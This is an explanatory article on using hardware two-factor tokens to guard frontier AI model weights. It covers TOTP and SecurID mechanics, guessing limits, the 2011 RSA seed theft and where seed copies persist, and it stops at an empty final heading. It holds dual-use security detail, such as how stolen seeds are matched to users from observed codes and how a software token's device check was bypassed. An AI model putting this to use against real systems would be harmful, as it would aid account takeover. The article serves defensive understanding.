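# Two-factor hardware authentication for protecting frontier AI model weights against theft

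## Why would anyone put a hardware token between people and model weights?

Two-factor hardware authentication checks a person's identity using something they know, such as a password, and a physical device they hold, called a hardware token. The token may be a fob that displays a short code or a small key that plugs into a computer. Many companies use tokens to guard email and payroll, and a company that trains frontier AI models (models at least as capable as the best of their time) can also use them to guard its model weights.

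### What a thief gets from one file

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. After training, they are stored on disk as one or more files, which total several terabytes for a large model. Anyone with those files and enough of the right processors can run the model.

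Training a frontier AI model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (here, pieces of words). At that rate, the money spent training GPT-4 once would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The sums have since grown. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), a news account of a Financial Times investigation, reports billions of dollars in investment behind the most powerful models. A thief who took the weights would also need the model's architecture, which specifies how they fit together, but RAND thinks it might be possible to work that out from the weights themselves. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that the trained model is the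 entire product for many providers, and a competitor who had it could serve it to customers at almost no extra cost.

A thief who copies the weights also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. Filters on questions and answers, usage monitoring and the power to close an abuser's account only work while the model runs on the developer's servers. The developer also trains the model to refuse some requests. That training is copied with the weights, but a thief can undo it with further training, and the *International AI Safety Report* finds this much easier with the weights in hand than through a company's website. Much of the resulting harm would fall on people outside the company. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives this as one reason AI companies left to themselves will spend too little on security.

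Stolen model weights also can't be recalled. A company can cancel a stolen password within minutes, but a stolen model keeps working on any machine that holds a copy. If the thief publishes it over a peer-to-peer network, there is no central host that could be asked to remove it; NTIA, a US government agency, notes that the BitTorrent protocol is designed to evade control by any one party. Citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Leaks are not quite thefts, however, and the *International AI Safety Report* reported no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The case for guarding weights therefore rests more on the harm a theft would do than on a record of past thefts. Because the loss can't be undone, most of the effort has to go into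 preventing the first copy.

The size of model weights now looks like weaker protection against theft than it once did. Terabytes leaving a building ought to attract attention, and RAND thought that size makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. But in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) showed that a thief who is willing to repair the model afterwards can compress it far beyond normal practice. They estimate that this could cut the transfer time from months to days. Their main tests used models much smaller than frontier ones, although they saw signs that larger models compress even better.

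Model weights are files stored in specific locations, which makes them easier to defend. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrast them with research know-how, which spreads through conversations, documents and memories. A company can keep its weights on a few servers and control access to them. Most staff who work with a model never need to read the raw file.

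### Three jobs for the gate

Authentication verifies who is making a request, while authorization determines what that person may do. For example, a researcher may be allowed to run a model but not to export it. People often confuse the two, which is a problem because even perfect authentication does nothing to restrict an employee who has more permission than the job requires.

Authentication and authorization are decisions that a running computer makes, so a thief can bypass them by stealing a backup disk or breaking into the storage system through a software flaw. Encryption protects the weights in those cases by scrambling the file so that it is useless without a key. The key is usually 256 bits, or 32 bytes, which is much less data to guard than terabytes of weights. But some machine must use the key whenever the model runs, so authentication and authorization are still needed to control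 who may use that machine.

### Why two factors, and why different ones

A knowledge factor is something a person can recite or type, such as a password or PIN, while a possession factor is an object, such as a hardware token. Fingerprints and faces are a third kind of factor, often used to unlock the object. Passwords and PINs are easy to copy, and the owner may never notice. An attacker on another continent can get a password through a fake login page, a leaked database or a guess. To use someone's token, a thief usually has to get hold of it, and the owner is likely to notice that it is missing.

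The gain comes from the difference between the two kinds. The chance that an attacker gets both factors is

P(password) × P(token, given the password).

A hardware token should be judged by how hard it is to defeat once an attacker has the password. To use invented numbers, if an attacker has a one in ten chance of stealing a given employee's password, and one in a hundred of the attackers who succeed can also get the token, the chance of getting both is one in a thousand. If the token were replaced with a second password typed into the same page, an attacker who tricked the employee out of one would almost certainly get the other, so the second password would add almost no protection. Real factors are never wholly independent, since a frightened employee may hand over both the password and the token.

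In the older design of hardware token, the token and the server hold the same secret. In one version, the server sends a random number, the token combines it with the secret using a fixed formula and returns the result, and the server does the same calculation and compares. A code token instead computes its code from a clock or counter and a secret called the seed. Someone who watches one exchange doesn't learn the secret and can't reuse the answer for the next challenge. However, the server checks each answer by computing it too, so a thief who copies the server's store of secrets can impersonate every user in it without touching their tokens.

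Public-key signatures remove that symmetry. The token creates two related numbers, keeps one as its private key and gives the other to the server as a public key. To log in, the token signs a fresh random challenge with the private key, and the server checks the signature with the public key. The public key can verify signatures but cannot make them, so a thief who copies the server's records cannot use them to log in. Hardware tokens that work this way are called security keys. Their security depends on the unproven mathematical assumption that the private key is hard to work out from the public one. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened some existing encryption; US authorities added, as ProtoThema reports, that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread.

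### Who is trying to get in

Whether these protections are enough depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines security levels SL1 to SL5 as the protection needed against each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the attacker definitions in full.

| Level | Attacker class it should stop | Upper scale of the operation | An example |
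|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1, amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| SL2 | OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone |
| SL3 | OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million | A disgruntled employee |
| SL4 | OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | A foreign intelligence agency on a routine operation |
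| SL5 | OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | A leading state pursuing one of its few highest priorities |

The attacker's budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4, and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. Higher levels also bring advantages other than money. At OC4 the attacker has legal cover and can intercept communications, and at OC5 RAND assumes expertise years ahead of anything public.

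RAND groups disgruntled employees with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. An insider has far less money and skill than ten professional hackers but starts with legitimate access. This difference matters for hardware tokens, which stop people from posing as employees but don't stop an actual employee, who can pass the check with their own token.

RAND also makes a weaker claim for the top level of its scale. It says that systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attackers they are meant to stop, but that one could only "plausibly" claim this of an SL5 system. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also uses "plausibly". The scale is based on expert judgment, including interviews with about thirty specialists, and nobody has tested it against real break-ins. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed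 sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against all attackers, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

RAND's benchmarks include multifactor authentication at SL1 and hardware security keys for sensitive interactions with the weights at SL2, so tokens are an early measure. The Financial Times's sources place OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3, which should put both companies past SL2.

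### One request, from login to decryption

A researcher at an imaginary laboratory wants to test last night's checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from partway through training. The laboratory has adopted several measures that RAND lists: a single login for internal systems, encrypted weights that never leave the servers, a separate system for keys, and a second person's approval for sensitive requests. Her request passes through six stages.

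1. She logs in. She types her password on the company's login page, which can also demand her token. In return her browser receives a session credential, a long random string that other internal systems accept as evidence of the login. Until it expires, the string stands in for both factors.

2. She asks for the checkpoint. She does this through a restricted program that can start a test but offers no way to download the file. Loading weights is a rarer and graver act than reading email, so the program can demand the token again and ignore the fact that she used it at nine o'clock.

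3. The authorization system looks up her permissions for this model. It can also hold the request until a colleague approves it, and the colleague can be made to use a token too. Here at last is a check that a dishonest researcher cannot pass alone.

4. The machines assigned to her test fetch the file from storage. They identify themselves with credentials of their own, and no person takes part, so a token has no natural place here. What they fetch is still encrypted.

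5. The machines ask for the key. The key that encrypted the weights lies beside the file, itself encrypted under an outer key, an arrangement called key wrapping. The outer key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant machine that uses keys on request without revealing them. Before the module unwraps anything, the key system can insist on a fresh signature from the researcher's security key, made for this checkpoint and this request.

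6. The machines decrypt the weights and load them into memory. No token can help any more, because anyone who controls those machines can read the weights. Protection at this stage has to come from the hardware that runs the model. It is still a field for development: the industry and government experts whom Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, consulted ranked hardware-protected computing for weights and other key components fourth in importance among all the security priorities they considered.

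The laboratory could require a token at four points: the login, the request, the approval and the release of the key. The choice affects which attackers the token stops. A token at login guards the researcher's account, but an attacker who steals her session string afterwards doesn't have to pass the check again, and one who reaches the storage and key systems another way never faces it. A token check at the release of the key is much closer to the weights, and a stolen session is not enough to pass it.

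Requiring a hardware token for every use of model weights is impractical because the same model may be serving customers on thousands of machines, and when one restarts, nobody is there to touch a security key. Those machines need a way to get the decryption key without a person, and a thief may prefer to attack that route rather than target a researcher who uses a token.

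## How does a time-based token prove that someone holds it?

A code token proves possession indirectly. If its seed exists only in the token and on the checking server, a person who types the right code has almost certainly just read it from the token.

One-time codes are the most common second factor on the internet. *Simple But Not Secure* (2024) counted 910 services offering two-factor authentication among the top 10,000, up from three in 2011. Two open standards describe how to compute the codes. In *HOTP*, M'Raihi, Bellare and colleagues (2005) based the code on a counter that goes up by one with each request. They wanted a method that any manufacturer could build cheaply, even into a SIM card, because the products then on sale tied customers to one company's hardware and software. In *TOTP*, M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011) replaced the counter with a clock and kept the rest of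 the method.

### From seed to code

The calculation starts with a seed, K, which must be at least 128 bits long. The time enters as a whole number, T:

T = ⌊(current Unix time − T0) / X⌋

code = Truncate(HMAC-SHA-1(K, T))

Unix time is the number of seconds since midnight UTC on 1 January 1970. T0, the start time for counting, is normally zero, and X, the time step, is normally 30 seconds. The half-brackets mean rounding down, so T rises by one every 30 seconds and the code changes with it.

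Everyone knows the time, so all the secrecy has to come from the seed. SHA-1 is a hash function that turns an input of any length into 20 bytes, and it is impractical to work back from those bytes to the input. HMAC mixes a secret, here the seed, into a hash. It applies SHA-1 twice, each time with a different key derived from the seed, and the result looks random to anyone who doesn't have the seed.

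Twenty bytes are too many to type at a login page, so the truncation step picks four of them. The last byte determines which four. The step then converts those four bytes into a decimal number and keeps the last six, seven or eight digits.

The TOTP standard includes test values that manufacturers can use to check their products. In one test, the seed is the text 12345678901234567890, stored as 20 bytes in ASCII, a standard code for characters. The time is 59 seconds after midnight on 1 January 1970.

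1. Divide 59 by 30 and round down. T is 1.

2. Compute HMAC-SHA-1 from the seed and T, with T written as eight bytes. The HOTP standard lists the result, here in hexadecimal (base 16, two symbols to a byte), with the bytes that matter in bold:

   75 a4 8a 19 d4 cb e1 00 64 4e 8a **c1 39 7e ea** 74 7a 2d 33 **ab**

3. Take the second symbol of the last byte. It is b, which is 11 in decimal. Counting from zero, byte 11 is c1, so the four chosen bytes are c1 39 7e ea.

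4. Set the first bit of those four bytes to zero, because some processors would read it as a minus sign. This turns c1 into 41, and 41397eea in decimal is 1094287082.

5. Keep the last eight digits. The code is 94287082. A six-digit token would show 287082.

One second later T becomes 2, the HMAC result changes completely and the eight-digit code is 37359152.

M'Raihi, Bellare and their co-authors proved that seeing past codes gives an attacker no useful help in working out the seed or the next code, provided that HMAC-SHA-1 looks like a random function to anyone without the key. Even an attacker who had seen about a trillion codes and could do 2^60 steps of computation would gain an advantage of only about 2^−78 over guessing. Truncation makes some six-digit codes slightly more likely, because the number of possible four-byte values is not a multiple of a million. Codes below 483,648 turn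 up one part in 2,147 more often than the rest.

The proof depends on an assumption about HMAC-SHA-1, and SHA-1 has a poor reputation. In February 2005 three researchers announced a faster way to find collisions, which are pairs of different inputs with the same hash. M'Raihi and colleagues argued that the attack did not affect the codes, because an attacker would need to find a collision under a key he cannot see. Token makers who prefer not to rely on that argument can use the newer SHA-256 or SHA-512, which the TOTP standard also allows.

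### The same job inside a SecurID fob

SecurID, the token family made by the US security company RSA, is older than both standards and uses its own algorithm. *securid AES tokens* (McLellan, 2004), a mailing-list post by a consultant to RSA, describes how it works. For 15 years the tokens used a secret method to combine a 64-bit seed with the time. In 2003 RSA introduced tokens that use AES, a public standard cipher that scrambles 16 bytes at a time under a key. The key is the seed, now 128 bits long. The token encrypts the time (eight bytes), its serial number (four) and padding (four), then displays part of the result as a code of six to eight digits, which changes every 60 seconds.

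The serial number makes large-scale attacks harder because an attacker has to target each token separately. Without it, he could in principle compute one library of codes for possible seeds and use it against every token.

RSA relied on controlling the seeds, not on hiding the new algorithm. It gave away software versions for phones and handheld computers, so anyone could take the algorithm apart, and python-securid's *Source code for securid.token* is an open-source imitation. RSA encoded a random seed into each hardware token at the factory and sent the customer a digitally signed file of the matching seeds. The customer's server would accept only seeds that carried RSA's signature.

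### Joining a PIN to the code

A fob alone is one factor, and anyone who picks it up can read the code on its display. RSA's *SecurID Tokens* describes the usual remedy, in which the user types a PIN followed by the code. RSA calls the combination a passcode. If the PIN is 4821 and the fob shows 159759, the user types 4821159759. RSA's server software looks up the user's PIN and seed, computes the code for the current minute, and refuses the login if the PIN or the code is wrong. A customer can also turn the PIN off and rely on the user's network password as the first factor.

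The PIN here is a short password, and NIST, the US standards agency, treats it as one. Its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* sets a minimum of eight characters for any password that a server checks, even when a second factor accompanies it. A four-digit SecurID PIN is too short to meet that requirement. NIST would accept the same four digits if the user typed them into the token itself, because the PIN would never leave the device and the device could shut down after ten wrong entries.

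Some tokens have a keypad for entering a PIN. Thales' *RB-1 tokens* describes one that produces no code until the user enters the PIN, and only the code crosses the network. The HOTP standard suggests a variant in which the token mixes the PIN into the seed before computing the code. A wrong PIN gives a wrong code, so a thief who finds the token has to test PINs against the server, which can count failed attempts. RSA also once sold a keypad model but no longer does.

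### When the clocks disagree

The fob and the server have separate clocks. A clock that gains one second a day is about six minutes fast after a year, which is enough to make every code wrong. Even with perfect clocks, a user may read a code in the last second before it changes and submit it in the next time step.

Servers therefore accept more than one code at a time. M'Raihi and colleagues recommend allowing at most one extra step for network delay. They leave the limit for clock drift to the operator, and give an example in which the server tries the current step and the two before it. With 30-second steps, a token could then run up to 89 seconds slow and still work. When an older code matches, the server records how many steps behind the token is and allows for that next time. A token in regular use can therefore drift a long way over the years and still work, but one left unused for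 a year may need an administrator to reset it.

RSA uses several ranges. RSA's *Explanation of Next Tokencode Mode and Small, Medium and Large authentication windows* (2015) gives the example of a server whose clock reads 16:25. It accepts a fob's codes for 16:24, 16:25 and 16:26 straight away. If the code belongs to a minute slightly further off, the server asks the user to wait for the next code and type that as well. A still wider range applies after several failures, again with a second code. RSA (2003) lists the number of codes in each range:

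| Token | Accepted at once | Accepted with the next code | Widest range, also with the next code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key fob | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| Token with a keypad | 5 | 9 | 21 |
| Software token | 21 | 25 | 141 |

A server can safely accept a wide range of codes if it asks for two in a row. When the range is 21 codes, a guesser has a 21 in a million chance of getting the first code right and a one in a million chance of getting the second, or about 2 in 100 billion overall. With a software token, however, the server accepts any of 21 codes without asking for a second. RSA explains that these ranges date from when office computers had inaccurate clocks, and it gives administrators a command to narrow them.

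Counter-based tokens can also get out of sync with the server. The token's counter goes up with every button press, including accidental ones, while the server's goes up only after a successful login. The server therefore checks the next few counter values as well.

A code may stay valid for a minute or more, so someone who glimpses it could use it again. Both the TOTP standard and NIST therefore require the server to accept each code only once. This is slightly inconvenient for users, who have to wait for a new code before logging in to a second system. The rule can also reveal an attack. If the server rejects a user's code as already used, NIST allows it to warn the user that an attacker may have logged in first. But the rule does not stop an attacker who submits the code before its owner does.

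### How long would guessing take?

A six-digit code has only a million possible values, so the design depends on the server limiting the number of guesses. M'Raihi and colleagues give a formula for an attacker's chance of success:

P ≈ s × v / 10^d

Here s is the number of codes the server accepts at any moment, v is the number of tries and d is the number of digits. With three accepted codes, five tries and six digits, the chance is 3 × 5 / 1,000,000, or 15 in a million. Two more digits would cut it to 15 in 100 million.

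NIST allows many more tries, up to 100 consecutive failures on one account. It chose this limit to balance the chance of a lucky guess against the trouble of recovering locked accounts. For a six-digit token with three accepted codes, 100 tries give an attacker a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing a code. That is small for one employee, but an attacker with the passwords of 1,000 employees who used 100 tries on each would have about a 26 percent chance of getting into at least one account. With five tries each, the chance falls to 1.5 percent.

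NIST's limit counts only consecutive failures, and it advises servers to reset the count once the real user logs in. An attacker could therefore make 99 guesses a day, and the employee's login each morning would clear the count. If nobody noticed, over 250 working days he would have about a 7 percent chance of guessing a valid code for a single account. A laboratory that guards model weights has good reason to set a much lower limit and investigate repeated failures, since it has few enough staff to telephone them.

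Microsoft's login system showed what happens when the limit fails. In 2024 researchers at the company Oasis Security found that they could guess their way past its six-digit codes. Hason (2025), in *Oasis Security Research Team Discovers Microsoft Azure MFA Bypass*, explained that Microsoft allowed ten wrong codes per login session but did not stop anyone from opening many sessions at once, each with ten new tries. The server also accepted a code for about three minutes, six times the standard step. In those three minutes the researchers could make enough guesses for a 3 percent chance of hitting the code, which implies about 30,000 guesses. An attacker who repeated this 24 times, in about 70 minutes, would have had better than even odds:

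1 − 0.97^24 ≈ 0.52

The attacker's true odds were somewhat better, because this calculation ignores the other codes that were valid at the same time. The attacker would have needed the victim's email address and password first, but the second factor is meant to protect accounts when an attacker already has both. Account owners received no warning of the failed attempts. Microsoft released a temporary fix on 4 July 2024 and a permanent one on 9 October. A much stricter limit now applies for about half a day after a number of failed attempts. According to SC Media's *Critical AuthQuake bug lets attackers bypass Microsoft MFA*, a Microsoft spokesperson said the company had seen no evidence of anyone using the technique against its customers.

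The HOTP standard had warned of this flaw 19 years earlier. It requires limits to apply across login sessions because attackers could otherwise guess in parallel. It also suggests that the server wait five seconds after the first failure, ten after the second and so on. With those delays, 100 failures would take about seven hours and 1,000 about 29 days.

Other companies have made the same mistake as Microsoft. *Domijn* (2026) tested companies that register internet domain names and found that some counted failed attempts by internet address instead of by account, which does little to stop an attacker with many addresses. The study checked for missing limits by sending 100 requests in one second. If a server kept answering at that speed and treated three codes as valid at any one time, an attacker would have a 50% chance of guessing a valid code within about 39 minutes. Software libraries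 can also lack limits. According to OSV, a database of software vulnerabilities, the login library Devise-Two-Factor sets no limit by default and leaves that to each application. OSV has since withdrawn the entry as a formal vulnerability, which is fair because the library's makers never promised a limit. But a developer who assumes the library includes one will leave the login page open to unlimited guessing.

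Hason recommends alerting account owners when someone enters a wrong code. Alerts for wrong passwords would mostly be noise, but a person who reaches the code page has already entered the right password. If that person isn't the owner, the owner needs a new password even if the intruder never guesses the code.

### No cable, no radio and a copy of every seed

A code token works well if guesses are properly limited. It needs no network, cable or radio, and the user can log in from any computer without installing anything. Malware on a laptop can't read codes directly from the fob, because the user has to read them from the display and type them in. RSA (2015) advertised that programs could read codes directly from its SecurID 800 when the user plugged it into a USB port. This saved typing but gave up part of the protection against malware.

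The design also uses only symmetric cryptography, in which both sides have the same key, so it avoids the unproven assumption behind security keys.

However, a code does not show what the token holder meant to approve. The token calculates the code from only the seed and the time, so a code that a researcher types to release one checkpoint would also release any other. An attacker who tricks her into typing it on a fake page can enter it on the real one.

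The other weakness is on the server. A well-run server stores only a salted hash of each password, which it compares with a hash of what the user types at login. A thief who copies the hashes still has to guess the passwords. A server can't protect seeds this way, because it needs the actual seed to compute the code it expects. Cryptographers have designed time-based codes that need no secret on the server, but HOTP, TOTP and SecurID all need one.

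To make the seeds harder to steal, both open standards recommend that operators encrypt them with tamper-resistant hardware and decrypt each one only when checking a code. The HOTP standard also describes a way to avoid storing the seeds. The server keeps one master key in a hardware security module and computes a token's seed when needed by hashing the master key with the token's serial number. The server then has only one secret to store, but anyone who obtained it could compute every token's seed, since serial numbers are not confidential.

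Even with both measures, the server must be able to use every seed. A large organisation may run several servers so that logins continue if one fails, and each of them needs the same ability. With SecurID, the manufacturer has the seeds before the customer receives the tokens. A limit on wrong codes won't stop a thief who copies a seed from any of these places, because his first code will be right.

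## What happens when the seed database is stolen?

In March 2011, intruders stole SecurID secrets from RSA. Companies were then using about 40 million of its tokens, according to the news site Finextra. The theft is unusually well documented, but people who dealt with it still disagree about how much of the stolen data the intruders could use.

### How the intruders reached the seeds

The attack began with an email sent on 3 March to one employee of EMC, RSA's parent company, and copied to three others. The attackers forged the sender's address to look like a recruitment website, used the subject "2011 Recruitment plan", and wrote one line asking the reader to open the attached spreadsheet. *How We Found the File That Was Used to Hack RSA* (Mikko, 2011) describes how the security company F-Secure found the original email five months later in a shared collection of suspicious files. The RSA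 executive Uri Rivner told a panel that the email had landed in the junk folder, but one of the four recipients took it out and opened the spreadsheet (Rashid, 2011, *RSA Executive Reveals More SecurID Breach Details*).

The spreadsheet contained an Adobe Flash object, which Excel ran automatically. The object exploited a flaw that Adobe had not yet patched, so RSA could not have prevented the infection by keeping its software up to date. It then installed Poison Ivy, a program that let the attackers control the computer remotely and open every network drive its user could open.

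The recipients were junior staff, so the intruders needed accounts with more access. *RSA* (djtechnocrat, 2011), a blogger's repost of a news report, quotes Rivner on how they got them. The intruders collected passwords from ordinary users, then from administrators and from the accounts that programs use, until they reached the servers they wanted. They gathered the data on other machines inside RSA's network, compressed and encrypted it, and sent it by FTP, an old file-transfer protocol, to a hacked computer at a hosting company.

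RSA kept the seeds on a server that staff called the seed warehouse, according to Andy Greenberg's 2021 Wired investigation, *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told*. A firewall separated the server from the rest of the network, but one connected machine drew seeds from it every 15 minutes so that RSA could encrypt them, write them to CDs and send them to customers. Greenberg also reports that an RSA analyst traced the stolen files to a hosting company's computer and tried to delete them, but the intruders had removed them moments before.

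An employee noticed that an outgoing data stream looked wrong and shut down production, which interrupted the transfer partway. Two former RSA executives gave this account to the podcast Malicious Life. One of them, Sam Curry, then RSA's chief technology officer, recalled that the company needed nearly three days to be sure it had lost SecurID secrets. The stolen data was encrypted, and nobody knew whether the intruders also had the key. At a meeting on 16 March, one manager pointed out that no law or contract required RSA to tell anyone. Art Coviello, who ran the company, decided to disclose the theft, and RSA did so the next day.

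### A guarded disclosure

RSA told customers very little about the theft. In the letter that EMC (2011) filed with the US financial regulator, Coviello wrote that the stolen information did not allow "a successful direct attack" on SecurID customers but might weaken their protection "as part of a broader attack". He did not mention seeds. In a note to customers, RSA added nine general recommendations, including strong PINs and closer monitoring of administrators, but did not advise anyone to replace a token.

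Outsiders worked out the rest from RSA's advice. Rich (2011), in *RSA Releases (Almost) More Information*, noticed RSA's explanation that an attacker would need information about the token, the customer, the user and the PIN, some of which RSA had never held. That made sense only if the thieves had taken token records. Rich thought RSA should admit this, since the admission would not help anyone who lacked the stolen data. ITPro's *RSA hackers exploit Adobe flaw* quotes a post on RSA's website in which Mischel Kwon, a former RSA vice president, argued that more detail would have created unintended risk. Rich's argument was stronger, because the thieves presumably knew what they had taken, while customers who didn't know had no good way to decide whether to stop trusting their tokens.

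### Lockheed Martin and the unconfirmed cases

On 21 May, nine weeks after the disclosure, the US defence contractor Lockheed Martin detected an attack and shut down remote access to its network. In a 2013 talk, its director of cybersecurity, Steve Adegbite, described an intrusion from around the time of that attack. According to Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013), the intruder logged in with a business partner's valid credentials, including the user's SecurID token. Threatpost's *How the RSA Attackers Swung and Missed at Lockheed Martin*, a report on the same talk, adds that the attackers first broke into a supplier, then used the stolen seeds to get onto Lockheed's network.

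The token check failed completely, and Lockheed's staff at first took the intruder for a new colleague. They became suspicious because he kept trying to open files unrelated to the user's work. They watched him for a while and shut him out before he removed anything sensitive. Lockheed also had a system that could refuse data to an authenticated user who had no valid reason to see it.

RSA confirmed on 2 June that the attackers had used information from the March theft against Lockheed. Coviello wrote in a second letter, which Finextra printed in full, that this was the only confirmed use so far. The evidence about other defence contractors is weaker. An executive at L-3 Communications wrote in an internal memo on 6 April that attackers were using "the compromised information" against the company. The headline of eWeek's *Northrop Grumman, L-3 Communications Hacked via Cloned RSA SecurID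 Tokens* (2011) presents the hacks as fact, but according to the article, the memo did not make clear whether anyone got in or how L-3 knew that SecurID was involved. L-3 refused to elaborate, according to IEEE Spectrum's *L-3 Communications Cyber Attacked Like Lockheed Martin*. Northrop Grumman abruptly closed remote access on 26 May and reset passwords across the company. But eWeek also cites a report that Northrop had replaced all its SecurID tokens straight after the March disclosure. If so, the stolen seeds would have been useless there.

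Curry later cast doubt on the Lockheed case too. In a second episode of Malicious Life, he said the intruders had taken about half of the SecurID data and came back in April. RSA first assumed they wanted the other half, but in October it found evidence that they had probably come for the decryption key, which meant they had never had the key. Curry concluded that the breach was "probably a non-event", and said RSA chose not to announce this because customers had already dealt with the risk. His version flatters RSA, and his employer in 2021 was the podcast's partner, but his account is first-hand.

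His version is hard to reconcile with what Lockheed saw. A source at the company told Greenberg that its staff watched the attackers enter SecurID codes while the real users still had their tokens. After Lockheed replaced those tokens, the attackers kept entering codes from the old ones. Someone who had only intercepted a few codes could not have done that. The attackers almost certainly had some seeds, though they might have found them somewhere other than RSA.

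After the attack on Lockheed Martin, RSA offered new tokens to companies that used SecurID to protect corporate networks and intellectual property, and fraud monitoring to banks and others with many scattered users. EMC (2011) recorded a special charge of $66.3 million for the second quarter, which its finance chief attributed to token replacement and transaction monitoring, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Schwartz (2011) noted that the charge excluded first-quarter costs. In eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack*, a Gartner analyst estimated that replacements would cost $1.30 per token, or about $52 million for all 40 million. EMC could easily afford this, with a quarterly profit of $546 million. Its figures do not include the work customers had to do.

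### One seed among 40 million

Suppose a thief has all 40 million seeds and their serial numbers, but no list of who holds which token. To log in as a particular researcher, he needs her username, her PIN and the right seed.

He can find the seed if he sees her log in. A fake login page or a program that records her typing would give him a code and the time she entered it. He then computes the code that each stolen seed would have produced at that moment and keeps the seeds that match. There are a million possible six-digit codes, so about 40 of the wrong seeds will match by chance. A second observed code eliminates nearly all of those. The expected number of wrong seeds that survive is

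wrong matches ≈ N × w / 10^(d × k)

where N is the number of stolen seeds, d the number of digits in a code and k the number of codes he has seen. The remaining term, w, allows for the token's clock. If the thief doesn't know how far it has drifted, he has to test each seed at several possible times, just as a server does when it accepts a range of codes.

| Codes seen | Clock known exactly (w = 1) | Clock within one minute (w = 3) | Clock within ten minutes (w = 21) |
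|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 120 | 840 |
| Two | 0.00004 | 0.00012 | 0.00084 |

Even with the widest range in the table, two codes identify the seed with more than 99.9 percent certainty. The second code doesn't need a wide range, because a clock hardly drifts between logins. Testing 40 million seeds at 21 clock times each takes 840 million encryptions, which one modern processor core can do in about a second. Longer codes make matching easier for the thief, because a single eight-digit code would leave only 0.4 wrong seeds on average if the clock is known.

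Sophos' *RSA compromise*, an analysis written soon after the theft by the security company Secureworks, warned customers about this kind of matching. It also noted that the same observation can reveal the PIN. Two recorded SecurID logins begin with the same digits, the PIN, and end with different ones.

The HOTP standard suggests a variant in which the token mixes the PIN into the seed, so the PIN never crosses the network. The thief then needs to observe only one more code than he would without the PIN. With 10,000 possible four-digit PINs for each of 40 million seeds, he has 400 billion combinations to test. One observed code leaves about 400,000 wrong combinations, two leave 0.4 on average, and three leave practically none.

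A thief who has never seen a code is much worse off. If he knows the researcher's employer bought 100,000 tokens, he can pick one of their seeds, compute its current code and try to log in. Five tries with five different seeds give him about a one in 20,000 chance of picking hers, and the server logs every failure. This is why RSA and Secureworks both told customers to look for repeated failures.

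### Where else the seeds are

A thief might find a seed in many places besides RSA's warehouse. Each copy has an ordinary purpose, but some remain after they are no longer needed.

| Place | Why it holds a copy | Whose codes a thief could compute |
|---|---|---|
| Factory equipment | To write the seed into the token | Everyone who receives a token from that production run |
| Maker's archive | To supply customers and replace lost files | Many customers' staff |
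| Delivery file | To load the seeds into the customer's server | One customer's staff |
| Authentication server and its duplicates | To compute the expected codes | Every user of that server |
| Server backup | To recover from a failure | Every user who has kept the same token since |
| Enrolment QR code | To pass the seed to a phone app | One user |
| The token or app itself | To compute the codes | One user |
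| Cloud copy of a phone app | To restore the app on a new phone | One user, for every account in the app |

Old backups of the seed database are easy to forget, but they remain useful to a thief because a fob keeps its seed for life, whereas a password from a three-year-old backup has probably changed. An enrolment QR code also stays usable. It usually contains the seed itself in a form that any phone can read, so an employee who photographs the code for safekeeping has made a working second token.

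Software tokens store the seed on an ordinary computer or phone, where malware can look for it. In *Operation Wocao* (2019), the Dutch security company Fox-IT described a Chinese espionage group that logged in to victims' networks with codes from SecurID software tokens. RSA's program normally imported a seed file only on the computer the administrator had issued it for. Fox-IT found that the program checked the computer's identity during the import but did not use it to compute codes, so an attacker could steal the file, change one instruction in his own copy of the program to skip the check, and generate valid codes. Fox-IT inferred that the group had probably done this.

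In 2023, the software company Retool discovered another place where seeds were copied. Google had added a feature to its Authenticator app that saved users' seeds to their Google accounts. An attacker tricked a Retool employee into giving him access to the employee's Google account and obtained the seeds for the employee's other logins. Retool's Snir Kodesh reported that the attacker used them to reach internal systems and take over the accounts of 27 customers, all in the cryptocurrency business. Retool had believed that its staff were using two factors, but the feature let anyone who could log in to an employee's Google account get the second factor too.

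In a more recent theft, this time on the server side, Goddard, Work and Andonov (2025), writing for Google, described a group that was breaking into SonicWall remote-access appliances even though the owners had installed every security update. Google's researchers had high confidence that the group was using passwords and one-time-code seeds it had stolen in earlier break-ins. SonicWall's *Urgent Advisory for Addressing Rootkits and Other Critical Vulnerabilities* also lists the reuse of stolen administrator credentials and seeds on patched systems. An update fixes the vulnerability, but a stolen seed works until someone replaces it.

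### What each remedy leaves exposed

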